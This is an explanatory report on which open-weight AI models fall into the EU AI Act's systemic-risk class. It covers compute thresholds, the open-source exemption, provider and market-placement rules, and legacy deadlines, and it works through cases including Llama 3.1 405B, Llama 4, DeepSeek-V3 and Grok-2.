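# Which open-weight AI models count as systemic-risk models under the EU AI Act

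## The systemic-risk class and why open weights do not escape it

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the large models that can do many kinds of work and that other firms build into their products. Any company that puts such a model on the EU market has documentation and copyright duties. The most capable of these models are classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models), and their providers must also test them, limit the dangers they pose and report serious incidents.

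An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba all release models this way. The Act is lenient towards open-source releases, but this leniency does not extend to models in the systemic-risk class, which face the strictest rules. For most released models, membership of that class depends only on the amount of computation used in training.

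The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces Chapter V through a department called the AI Office. National regulators do not enforce it.

### General-purpose models

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other companies' systems and applications. The definition applies however the model reaches the market, so it covers free downloads as well as paid online services. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

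The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply the measurable test that is missing above. They treat a model as indicatively general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, as text or speech, or images or video from text. The threshold derives from a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as the typical compute needed to train such a model. It chose compute over separate counts of parameters and data because compute is usually proportional to the two multiplied together, so a single number reflects both.

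The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model built only to transcribe speech might use 10^24 FLOP and produce text, yet not count as general-purpose because transcription is all it does well. A model below the threshold counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can handle a wide range of tasks. For the released models that matter here, general-purpose status is hardly in doubt, because a chat model trained with close to 10^25 FLOP has used roughly 100 times the threshold amount.

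### Systemic risk and high-impact capabilities

Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than everyday usage does. The risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale down the value chain, through the products that other firms build on the model.

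The systemic-risk class is separate from the Act's better-known category of "high-risk" AI systems, though readers new to the Act often confuse the two. A system is high-risk because of what people use it for, such as recruitment, while a model is in the systemic-risk class because of what it can do. A small open-weight model inside a recruitment tool may be part of a high-risk system without being near the systemic-risk class, and a very large model can belong to the class with no high-risk use.

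Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison, as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the leading general-purpose models. The definition includes no list of dangerous skills and no fixed score. The European Commission accepts that the bar therefore rises as the best models improve.

The definition shifts whenever a stronger model appears, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. A model can therefore exceed the threshold while being well behind the best models of its day. The Act lets the provider argue that its model is an exception and lets the Commission adjust the threshold, but the existing threshold applies until one of these remedies takes effect.

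### Two ways into the class

Article 51 of the AI Act opens two routes, and either is enough.

The first way a model can fall into the systemic-risk class is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Commission is meant to assess with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. In practice, classification relies mostly on a presumption. A general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider shows otherwise. This total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and some generation of synthetic training data.

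The second route is a Commission decision that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first group. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines, this route exists for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold.

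Only the second route is designation in the ordinary sense, though people often call all models in the class "designated models". A model usually enters the class by crossing 10^25 FLOP, and its provider's duties start at that moment, without any decision by the Commission. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but the model's status does not depend on the notification. A provider that contests the classification must still comply while the Commission considers its arguments.

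The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it but did not. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the threshold condition, and the provider may be fined for failing to notify. If a model enters the class only through the Annex XIII criteria, the duties begin when the provider learns of the designation.

The lack of a Commission decision is strong, though not conclusive, evidence that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is outside the systemic-risk class, but it does not show whether a model above that threshold is. Article 51(1)(a) bases the class on capabilities, and exceeding 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. A model trained with less compute that matched the best in the world would therefore seem to satisfy the wording. But the European Commission noted in July 2025 that providers must notify it only if their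 models meet the compute threshold or a related test for heavily modified models, unless it adds further benchmarks through a delegated act (a legal act that amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole). A frontier-level model with modest training compute would most likely enter the class by designation.

### What classification adds

A provider in the class owes everything that other providers owe, plus four things under Article 55(1):

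- evaluation of the model with standardised protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assessment and mitigation of systemic risks at EU level;
- tracking and reporting of serious incidents to the AI Office;
- adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

These duties last for the model's whole life, but some are hard to apply once the weights are public. The cybersecurity duty is partly meant to prevent theft of the model, which is no longer a concern once anyone may download it. The Commission can also require a provider to recall a model from the market, but a recall does not erase copies already on other people's machines. Much of the practical burden for open-weight developers therefore falls before release, when testing can still change what they publish.

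### The open-source exemption and where it ends

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt some providers of general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to firms that build on the model, and appointing an authorised representative in the EU if they are based outside it. These providers must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

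The reason for the split is transparency. Publishing a model's weights, a description of its architecture and instructions for use already discloses much of what the documentation would contain. It discloses very little about the training data, so the European Commission still requires the copyright policy and the summary.

"Open-weight" and "open-source" are not the same thing for this purpose. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the weights, the architecture and the information on use must all be public. The Commission treats a licence as too restrictive if it:

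- limits the model to research or non-commercial use;
- forbids redistribution;
- demands a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users;
- requires separate commercial licences for particular uses.

A licence may require attribution and require derivatives to carry the same licence. It may also include proportionate restrictions aimed at serious dangers to safety or fundamental rights.

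A provider also loses the exemption if it monetises the model, which includes charging for commercial use while academics use it free, or offering it only on the provider's own paid or advertising-funded platform. Selling optional support does not count as monetisation. Quite a few models that anyone can download would fail one of these tests, and their providers must meet the full set of ordinary duties even when the models are small.

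The open-source exemptions apply only to models without systemic risk. Article 53(2) of the AI Act ends with the sentence "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks", and Article 54(6) sets the same limit on the exemption from appointing an authorised representative. The provider of an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has the same duties as the provider of a closed model of that size, however permissive the licence.

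| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model that meets the open-source conditions | Systemic-risk model, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Art. 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for firms building on the model, Art. 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Art. 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Art. 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
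| EU representative, for non-EU providers, Art. 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission, Art. 52(1) | No | No | Yes, if above the compute threshold |
| The four additional duties, Art. 55(1) | No | No | Yes |

### How much weight the guidelines carry

The 10^25 threshold, the definitions and the open-source exemption are in the Act and are legally binding. The 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models appears only in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, as does most of the detail on counting compute, modified models and acceptable licences. The Commission states in the guidelines that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also states that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

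A provider may therefore disagree with the guidelines and turn out to be right, but it should expect the AI Office to start from them, and it would have to win the point in court. For someone classifying a model from outside, the guidelines are the best available predictor of how the regulator will treat it. However, the Commission insists on case-by-case assessment, so no figure in the guidelines settles a marginal case alone. The Commission can also amend or withdraw the guidelines much more easily than anyone can change the Act.

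The threshold may also change. In May 2026, the European Commission's overview page for providers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, described the 10^25 figure as "currently under review".

### The timetable

Three dates matter for Chapter V, each falling on 2 August of a different year. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the longer document, lists them as follows.

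- **2 August 2025:** the duties began to apply. Providers of models released from then on had to comply, and the Commission could already designate models and rule on providers' objections.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's enforcement powers began. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
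- **2 August 2027:** the deadline for legacy models, those that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

During the first of those years the duties were law but the Commission could not penalise anyone for ignoring them. That period is over.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the three dates above. Its only change to Chapter V concerns how the Commission approves codes of practice, the voluntary documents that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance.

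### The order of steps

Someone with a released model in front of them can work through the classification in this order.

1. Identify the provider, which is normally whoever developed the model and released it under its own name, and check that the model is on the EU market. Uploading weights to a public repository for download in the EU is enough.
2. Find the date on which the model first reached that market. A date before 2 August 2025 gives the provider longer to comply but does not take the model out of the class.
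3. Confirm that the model is general-purpose.
4. Establish the cumulative training compute, from the developer's own figures where they exist and by estimate where they do not.
5. Compare the result with 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the model is in the class unless the Commission has accepted the provider's argument for an exception.
6. If the result is at or below the threshold, check whether the Commission has designated the model anyway.
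7. Read the licence last, and only if the model has turned out to be outside the class, to see whether the open-source exemption applies.

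## Who is the provider, and are the weights on the EU market?

The duties in Chapter V fall on providers, so classifying a model starts with identifying the person or company that provides it. Under Article 2, the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer in Hangzhou or California that does so comes under the Act even if it has no office or staff in Europe. The Digital Omnibus changed other parts of Article 2 in 2026 but not this rule.

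Two other paragraphs of Article 2 apply only to AI systems, and a set of weights is a model. Paragraph 12 exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. This exemption does not cover open weights. Paragraph 1(c) brings in foreign providers of systems whose output people use in the EU. A foreign model is therefore not on the EU market merely because people in Europe read some of its answers.

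### The provider

*Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. The provider does not have to charge for it.

If a company pays a contractor to train a model and then releases it under its own brand, the company is the provider, not the contractor. If several organisations build a model for a consortium, the European Commission will usually regard the coordinator as the provider, but it accepts that in some cases the consortium itself may be.

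Most open-weight developers publish through a hub, a website that hosts models from many sources. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to a repository run by another company is the provider. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, does not take on Chapter V duties for the models it hosts. It is not an importer or distributor under the Act either, because those definitions cover only AI systems. Article 2(5) leaves the EU's liability rules for online intermediaries unchanged, so those rules mainly determine a hub's responsibility for unlawful uploads.

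Popular weights soon appear under other accounts, often as exact copies. The original provider remains the provider of an exact copy, since the person who uploaded it did not develop the model. However, someone who heavily retrains the model may become the provider of the modified version.

### When a download counts

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as making a model available on the EU market for the first time. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying a model for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free.

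The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the EU market include the usual open-weight release, in which a developer first uploads the model to a hub or similar public site from which people in the EU can download it. The developer does not need a European server, a European customer or a version in a European language. Other examples are access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model remotely), a cloud service, a software library, a website chatbot and a mobile app. Any one of these is enough, and the earliest counts. If a developer offered a model through an API in the EU in spring and published the weights in autumn, it placed the model on the market in spring, which matters for the compliance deadline.

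The words "on the Union market" are deliberate. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft and final guidelines and finds that the draft did not consistently mention the EU in its examples, while the final text does so in each one. Uploading a model to a hub that blocks downloads from the EU therefore does not, by itself, place the model on the EU market.

#### "In the course of a commercial activity"

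Article 3(10) covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and it makes no difference whether anyone pays for them. A developer therefore cannot argue that its activity is non-commercial only because it gives the weights away. Whether the activity is commercial must depend on the setting in which the developer supplies the model.

The structure of the Act supports this reading. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt some open-source developers from certain provider duties, but a developer is a provider only if it has placed a model on the market, which requires a commercial activity. If a free download could never be commercial, most of the open-source exemption would apply to no one. Legislators evidently expected that a company could release a model for free and still be a provider.

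The Commission refers readers to its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, for the general meaning of placing on the market. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context, judged by factors such as the regularity of supply and the supplier's intentions. A company that publishes weights to win users for its paid services, or to get other firms to build on its technology, easily fits that description, while a doctoral student who uploads one experimental model probably does not.

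Universities and research non-profits are a harder case. In a footnote explaining its choice of 10^23 FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model, the European Commission set aside several smaller models that non-commercial groups had trained only for research, because it did not consider them representative of the models the Act is meant to cover. The footnote hints at how the Commission thinks but creates no exemption. Article 2(6) does exempt models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. The word "sole" makes this exemption narrow, so a non-profit that releases a capable chat model under a licence allowing any commercial use would have trouble relying on it.

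Whether a free release counts as commercial activity will seldom matter for systemic-risk models, because the developers of open-weight models trained with close to 10^25 FLOP are mostly companies that have their own AI products or services and release models for free as part of that business.

### Keeping a model off the EU market

A developer can try to avoid the Act by keeping its model off the EU market. Not releasing the model in Europe isn't enough, because other firms may bring it there inside their products. The guidelines treat such cases as follows.

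| How the model reaches the EU | Provider of the model, in the Commission's view |
|---|---|
| The developer uses it in its own chatbot or app there | The developer |
| The developer supplies it to a firm in the EU, which builds a product on it | The developer |
| A firm obtains it outside the EU and sells a product built on it in the EU | The developer, once the product is on the EU market |
| The same, but the developer has clearly excluded the EU | The firm that sells the product |

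The last row describes the only way for a developer to avoid being the provider, and Orrick lists it among the changes that first appeared in the final guidelines. The European Commission requires the developer to have excluded the model's distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in systems intended for that market. The guidelines offer no sample wording and leave unclear whether a licence term is enough or the developer must also block downloads. A developer that did both, and ran no service of its own on the model in Europe, would have the strongest case that it had excluded the EU market.

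If the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the firm in the last row would have to notify the Commission and take on all the Article 55 duties, even though it only built an application on the model. It can test the weights, but it may know very little about the training data or even the amount of compute used in training.

Such a firm would have a decent legal argument that it is not the provider, because Article 3(3) describes a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and the firm has done neither. The Commission made its rule so that someone is responsible for the compliance of every general-purpose model used in the EU. But the guidelines cannot change the Act, and a court might decide that the Act's definition does not cover such firms. Until one does, a firm in the EU that plans to use a model with an EU exclusion should expect the AI Office to treat the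 firm as the provider.

A licence that excludes people in the EU is very unlikely to count as open-source under the Act, because it does not let everyone access, use and share the model. In its discussion of open-source licences, the European Commission allows checks on who is downloading only if they do not discriminate unfairly, and it gives country of origin as an example of unfair discrimination. If the exclusion turned out to be inadequate, the developer would be the provider and would probably have lost the open-source exemption too.

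### The Llama 4 clause

Meta's Llama 4, a family of open-weight models released in April 2025, is a good test case because its terms contain an explicit EU restriction. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds licence rights to the family's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies whose principal place of business is there. The restriction does not apply to end users of a product or service that contains such a model.

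Meta had announced the approach in 2024. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, the company blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" without specifying its concerns, and said it would still release a text-only Llama in Europe. ITPro's headline pointed to privacy rules, while IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* gave the AI Act as the likely motive. Meta's motive does not affect how its models are classified.

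The clause is clear about who gets a licence, but it sorts people by where they live or have their headquarters, while the Commission's test concerns the market on which the model ends up. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* asks whether a firm based outside the EU can develop a product with the multimodal models and distribute it within the EU, and the answer begins with "Yes". The same page lets an employee who lives in the EU use the models at work for a non-EU employer. The clause therefore allows the kind of integration that the guidelines require a developer to exclude.

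On that reading, the exclusion does not stop Meta from becoming the provider of a model on the EU market. If a company in Texas builds an assistant on Llama 4 and sells it in France, which Meta has permitted, Meta would be the model's provider from the day the assistant reached the French market. Meta would also be the provider if it ran Llama 4 in its own service in the EU, regardless of the licence, because the first row of the table would apply.

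Meta could answer that the clause is public and explicitly refuses European companies any right to use the models. This argument is stronger where a company in Berlin takes the weights without a licence and sells a product built on them, because Meta has plainly excluded that company. But the test in the guidelines is whether the developer has excluded the EU market, and an exclusion that lets in every competitor based outside the EU is hard to call unequivocal. Anyone classifying Llama 4 should treat Meta as the provider and note that the point is open to dispute.

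The clause may not affect every model whose policy contains it, so this also needs checking. The policy for Llama 3.3 has the same sentence. When the user ptrdvn asked on Hugging Face, in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, whether it covered the 70-billion-parameter model, Meta's Llama account began its reply by pointing out that the model is text only. The clause therefore does not restrict Europeans' use of that model, which is on the EU market like any other download.

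#### When copies circulate

Licence terms bind people who accept them, but they do not stop the files from being shared. For the earlier Llama 3.2 multimodal models, Meta added a technical barrier. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes the notice on the models' Hugging Face pages, which told visitors that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. The barrier makes it easier to prove that Meta intended to keep the models out of the EU, but someone outside the EU can still download the weights and upload them again where Europeans can reach them.

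The guidelines deal with excluded models only when someone builds them into a system. They do not mention copies of the weights that a third party has put online. Under the wording of the Act, the uploader is not the provider, because they neither developed the model nor had it developed. A developer that really had excluded the EU could say that it never made the model available there. The weights might then sit on a European server without any provider until someone sold a product that used them, when the rule for integrators would apply.

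This gap matters less for Llama 4 than it might for other models, because Meta's permission to non-EU firms already weakens the exclusion. It would matter a lot for a developer that wrote and enforced a complete exclusion. Such a developer would have more trouble calling its exclusion unequivocal the more openly it tolerated copies on sites serving Europe.

### Authorised representatives

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Under Article 3(5), the representative can be any person or company located or established in the EU that has accepted a written mandate. A US developer could appoint its own Irish subsidiary, for example, and a developer with no European presence could hire a firm that offers this service.

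Article 54 fixes the minimum content of the mandate. The representative must have the power to:

- verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its duties under Article 53 and, for a systemic-risk model, Article 55;
- keep a copy of that documentation available to the AI Office and national authorities for ten years after the model reached the market, together with the provider's contact details;
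- give the AI Office, on a reasoned request, whatever it needs to check compliance;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model, including when it is part of someone else's product.

The authorities may contact the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. The provider must enable the representative to do its job, which in practice means sharing documents that the provider might prefer to keep private.

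The representative must also end the mandate if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaching its obligations under the Act, and it must immediately tell the AI Office that it has done so and why. A careful firm will therefore want to see evidence of compliance before it accepts a mandate, especially for a model whose provider owes the Article 55 duties.

Open-source developers don't need a representative for an ordinary model, but they do for one in the systemic-risk class. The exemption is based on what an open release already discloses. Public weights don't show how the developer assessed systemic risks, whether it reported a serious incident or how it protected the model before release, so the AI Office needs someone who can answer those questions.

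A developer that expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP will know the size of the training run in advance and can appoint a representative before release. The timing is less clear when the Commission designates a model that is already public, because Article 54 only requires an appointment before the model reaches the market and sets no separate deadline for this case. Since the systemic-risk duties begin when the provider learns of the designation, the safest assumption is that it needs a representative at once.

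#### Who has appointed one

Outsiders will find it difficult to learn who represents a given developer, because Article 54 requires the representative to show its mandate to the AI Office on request but does not require anybody to publish it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has named Prighter EU Rep, a firm in Vienna, as its representative under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Several EU laws oblige foreign companies to have a contact point in the EU, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (the law on online platforms) and now the AI Act (Friedl, 2025). A mandate under one does not cover the others. Prighter could also represent DeepSeek under the AI Act, but only if it accepted a mandate for the tasks in Article 54, and there is no public sign that it has.

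If DeepSeek or a US developer has not announced a representative, that is weak evidence of a breach. The developer may have appointed one without publicity, or its model may qualify for the open-source exemption or be a legacy model whose deadline has not yet come. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model complain about suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to appoint a representative.

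### DeepSeek's dispute over jurisdiction

This assumes the developer accepts that EU law applies to it. DeepSeek at first did not, and its dispute with European data-protection authorities shows what can happen as a result. That dispute concerned the GDPR and DeepSeek's chatbot, not the AI Act or the company's downloadable weights, so it is better evidence of how a developer might behave than of how the AI Act would apply.

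*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes a dispute between DeepSeek and the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked two DeepSeek companies, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing, what personal data they collected and where they stored it. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was gone, but that the website still worked in Italy and people who had already registered could still use the service. On 30 January it banned the companies from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The ban was still in force a year later.

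Other authorities had the same difficulty. Luxembourg's regulator warned that without an EU representative, people would find it hard or even impossible to exercise their rights. Because DeepSeek had no European base, it also had no single lead regulator, and authorities in several countries could proceed in parallel. DeepSeek relented in May 2025, when it told the Greek authority that it had appointed Prighter as its representative. The Greek authority closed that part of its case the following day.

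Berlin had less success. Its commissioner asked DeepSeek to bring its data flows to China into line with the GDPR or withdraw its apps from German app stores. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner sent notices to Apple and Google in June 2025 describing the app as illegal content, but both companies left it up.

In South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek suspended new downloads at the regulator's request, appointed a local representative, changed its practices and returned to the app stores within about ten weeks. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and partly to commercial incentives. They also found that European pressure had kept DeepSeek's share of Western markets low while its use grew quickly elsewhere, so the company can treat the European market as optional.

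DeepSeek's argument to the Garante that it had not entered the Italian market would be weaker under the AI Act. Under the GDPR, the Garante had to show that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy. Under the AI Act, the Commission would only have to show that a model's developer had put the weights on a public hub for download in the EU as part of its business, and removing an app from a store does not affect that. The Commission is also the only enforcer for these models, so a developer could not exploit differences between national authorities.

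Enforcing a decision would be harder. The Garante could prohibit a service that DeepSeek ran itself, but people and companies in Europe can run downloaded weights on their own machines without DeepSeek's involvement. A fine would have little effect on a company with no assets or revenue in the EU. The firms that build products on the model are much easier to reach, but they become its providers only if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market. A developer that denies that the Act applies but still lets Europeans download its weights remains the provider and is in breach of its duties.

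## Models released before August 2025 and their later versions

Several of the largest open-weight models reached the EU market before 2 August 2025. Article 111(3) of the Act gives providers of these legacy models until 2 August 2027 to "take the necessary steps in order to comply".

Only the date of first availability in the EU counts, so a developer that finished training in June 2025 but first uploaded the weights on 5 August 2025 does not have a legacy model. Article 111(3) sets no earliest date, so the extra time also covers Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, shortly before the Act entered into force.

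### What the extra two years change

Article 111(3) only postpones the duties. Meta will have to meet all of them for Llama 3.1 405B from August 2027, even if it never changes the model again. By contrast, under Article 111(2), the Act applies to older high-risk systems only if their designs change significantly after the relevant date, except for systems for public authorities, which have their own deadline. A private company's old recruitment tool might therefore stay outside the high-risk rules permanently.

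Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but the extra time does not affect whether a model counts as a systemic-risk model. A 2024 model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP still counts as one.

Providers of models released before August 2025 will not get the year without fines that providers of newer models had. If they lack the required documents on 2 August 2027, they could be fined immediately.

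The date of release already matters in enforcement. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal compliance talks. A company that released all its models before August 2025 could reasonably answer such a request by saying that it owes no summary until 2027.

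### The Digital Omnibus left the deadline alone

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left Article 111(3) unchanged. It rewrote Article 111(2) on high-risk systems and added Article 111(4), which gives providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), the rule on marking AI-generated content.

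The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which already include the new deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028 for high-risk systems, still give 2 August 2027 as the deadline for older general-purpose models. The later dates do not apply to these models.

### What the Commission excuses

Some of the duties concern choices that a provider made years ago. A copyright policy adopted in 2027 cannot change which web pages a company copied in 2023. The European Commission therefore does not require providers of legacy models to retrain them, or to make them unlearn material, in three situations:

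- it is not possible to do this for past actions;
- some of the information about the training data is not available;
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and in the public summary of training content.

This relief is narrow and does not excuse the provider of an old systemic-risk model from testing the model, assessing its risks or reporting serious incidents, all of which it can do without a complete record of the training data. The European Commission's April 2025 consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), linked the point about retraining to copyright measures, and the final text still directs the provider to explain any gaps in the copyright policy and the training summary.

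The guidelines do not explain how a provider should reduce the risks of weights that have been in circulation for three years. The provider can at least test the weights, document the results and publish a safer version.

### One pre-training run, one model

Developers often keep improving a model for a year or more after release, under new version numbers. The later versions have a legacy date only if they count as the same model, and the Act does not define when an updated model becomes a new one.

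The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pre-training run, the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning and other improvements may follow. If the provider later changes the model, or has someone change it on its behalf, the result still counts as the same model, whether the change happens before or after release. The Commission chose this broad approach because developers constantly compress, merge and retrain their models, which makes it hard to tell where one ends and the next begins.

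The guidelines state that the extra time under Article 111(3) covers legacy models throughout their lifecycle. If a provider released a model in 2024 and builds a new version on the same pre-training run in 2026, the new version would therefore count as the same model and have the same August 2027 deadline.

The Commission does not state this conclusion explicitly, and lawyers have been cautious about it. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) finds that the lifecycle rule strengthens the argument that a provider keeps the old date when it modifies a legacy model, but calls the guidance partial and advises a holistic assessment. The inference still seems strong, because the Commission had no obvious reason to mention the whole lifecycle in its paragraph on legacy models unless it wanted the extra time to cover later development.

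Before the guidelines came out, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) urged the Commission to adopt an even broader rule, extending the extra time to every later version of a legacy model, including versions made by other companies. The law firm reasoned that it makes little sense to document a change to a model's architecture when nobody has yet had to document the architecture itself, an argument that applies well to updates by the original provider. It also warned that private parties might sue over non-compliant models from August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines.

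The Commission did not go that far for other companies. A firm that heavily retrains another company's legacy model may become the provider of the new version. Clifford Chance thinks the rules should then apply to that version without the extra time, although it expects practical difficulties.

Because the lifecycle rule treats all the versions as one model, the Commission expects the original provider to monitor the model's compute throughout the lifecycle. A legacy model that began below 10^25 FLOP could enter the systemic-risk class if later training by the same provider takes the total above that threshold.

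### Three cases

| Model | First release | Later release | Legacy model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024, as weights | None that affects the date | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024, as weights | V3.1 and V3.2, after 2 August 2025 | Yes, and so are the later versions if they share V3's pre-training run |
| Grok-2 | 2024, as a service | Weights in August 2025 | Yes, if the 2024 service was open to users in the EU |

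#### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is the simplest case. Meta trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP, which puts it in the systemic-risk class. Because Meta released the weights more than a year before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply. The model handles only text, so Meta's refusal to license its multimodal models in the EU does not affect it.

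A newer Llama model that Meta pre-trained separately is a different model with its own release date under the Act. One such model, Llama 4, came out in April 2025, but its date under the Act is less certain because of the EU clause in its licence. If the licence kept the original upload from counting as a release on the EU market, the date would be the day Meta or another company first offered a product built on Llama 4 there. If that day was after 2 August 2025, Llama 4 is not a legacy model.

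#### DeepSeek-V3 and its successors

DeepSeek published V3's weights in December 2024, so V3 itself is a legacy model. It released V3.1 in August 2025, after the duties began, and V3.2 later that year. DeepSeek says it made V3.1 by further pre-training V3's base model on long documents, and developed V3.2 from V3.1 to process long texts with less computation.

By DeepSeek's account, all three share one large pre-training run, so the Commission should treat them as one model with a deadline of August 2027, despite the new version numbers. This conclusion assumes that DeepSeek's description is accurate and that the extra pre-training was too small to count as a new run.

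The answer matters even if the V3 family is below 10^25 FLOP. If V3.1 were a new model, DeepSeek would have needed at least a copyright policy and a training summary for it on the day of release, and the Commission could have fined it since August 2026 for not having them.

DeepSeek has claimed that its service never entered the Italian market. If it made the same claim about its models and the EU market, it would undermine its case for the extra time to comply, which is only for models placed on the EU market before August 2025.

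#### Grok-2

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offered Grok-2 as a service in 2024 and published the weights in August 2025, after the duties had begun. If people in the EU could use Grok-2 through a chatbot, an app or an API in 2024, xAI placed it on the market then, and the later upload was a new way of supplying an old model.

Someone checking the date should therefore find out whether the service was open to EU users before 2 August 2025. If it was not, the upload was the first release on the EU market and xAI's duties applied immediately.

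A provider that offered a model as a service before August 2025 could publish the model's weights as late as July 2027 without having met the testing duties in Article 55. Publishing the weights would not make it a new model, because the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development, market availability and use.

### How much new pre-training makes a new model

In its April 2025 draft, the European Commission proposed that another large pre-training run by the same company would always produce a distinct model. Other changes by the company would do so if they used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold, which was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the ordinary duties and about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties.

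For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the lower figure was only 0.03% of the original compute, so almost any serious update would have created a distinct model for documentation and copyright purposes. The final guidelines dropped the one-third test for the original provider, as Clifford Chance points out, but kept a version of it for third parties. Clifford Chance still concludes that a new large pre-training run creates a new model, but neither the Act nor the guidelines set a minimum size for such a run.

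A provider that continues pre-training an old model on a large amount of new data could argue that the model keeps its old date, because the Commission counts any later development as part of the same lifecycle and sets no upper limit. It could add that the large pre-training run is supposed to be the foundational one, and that training from existing weights builds on a foundation that is already there. The drafting history supports this reading, since the Commission consulted on a limit and then left it out.

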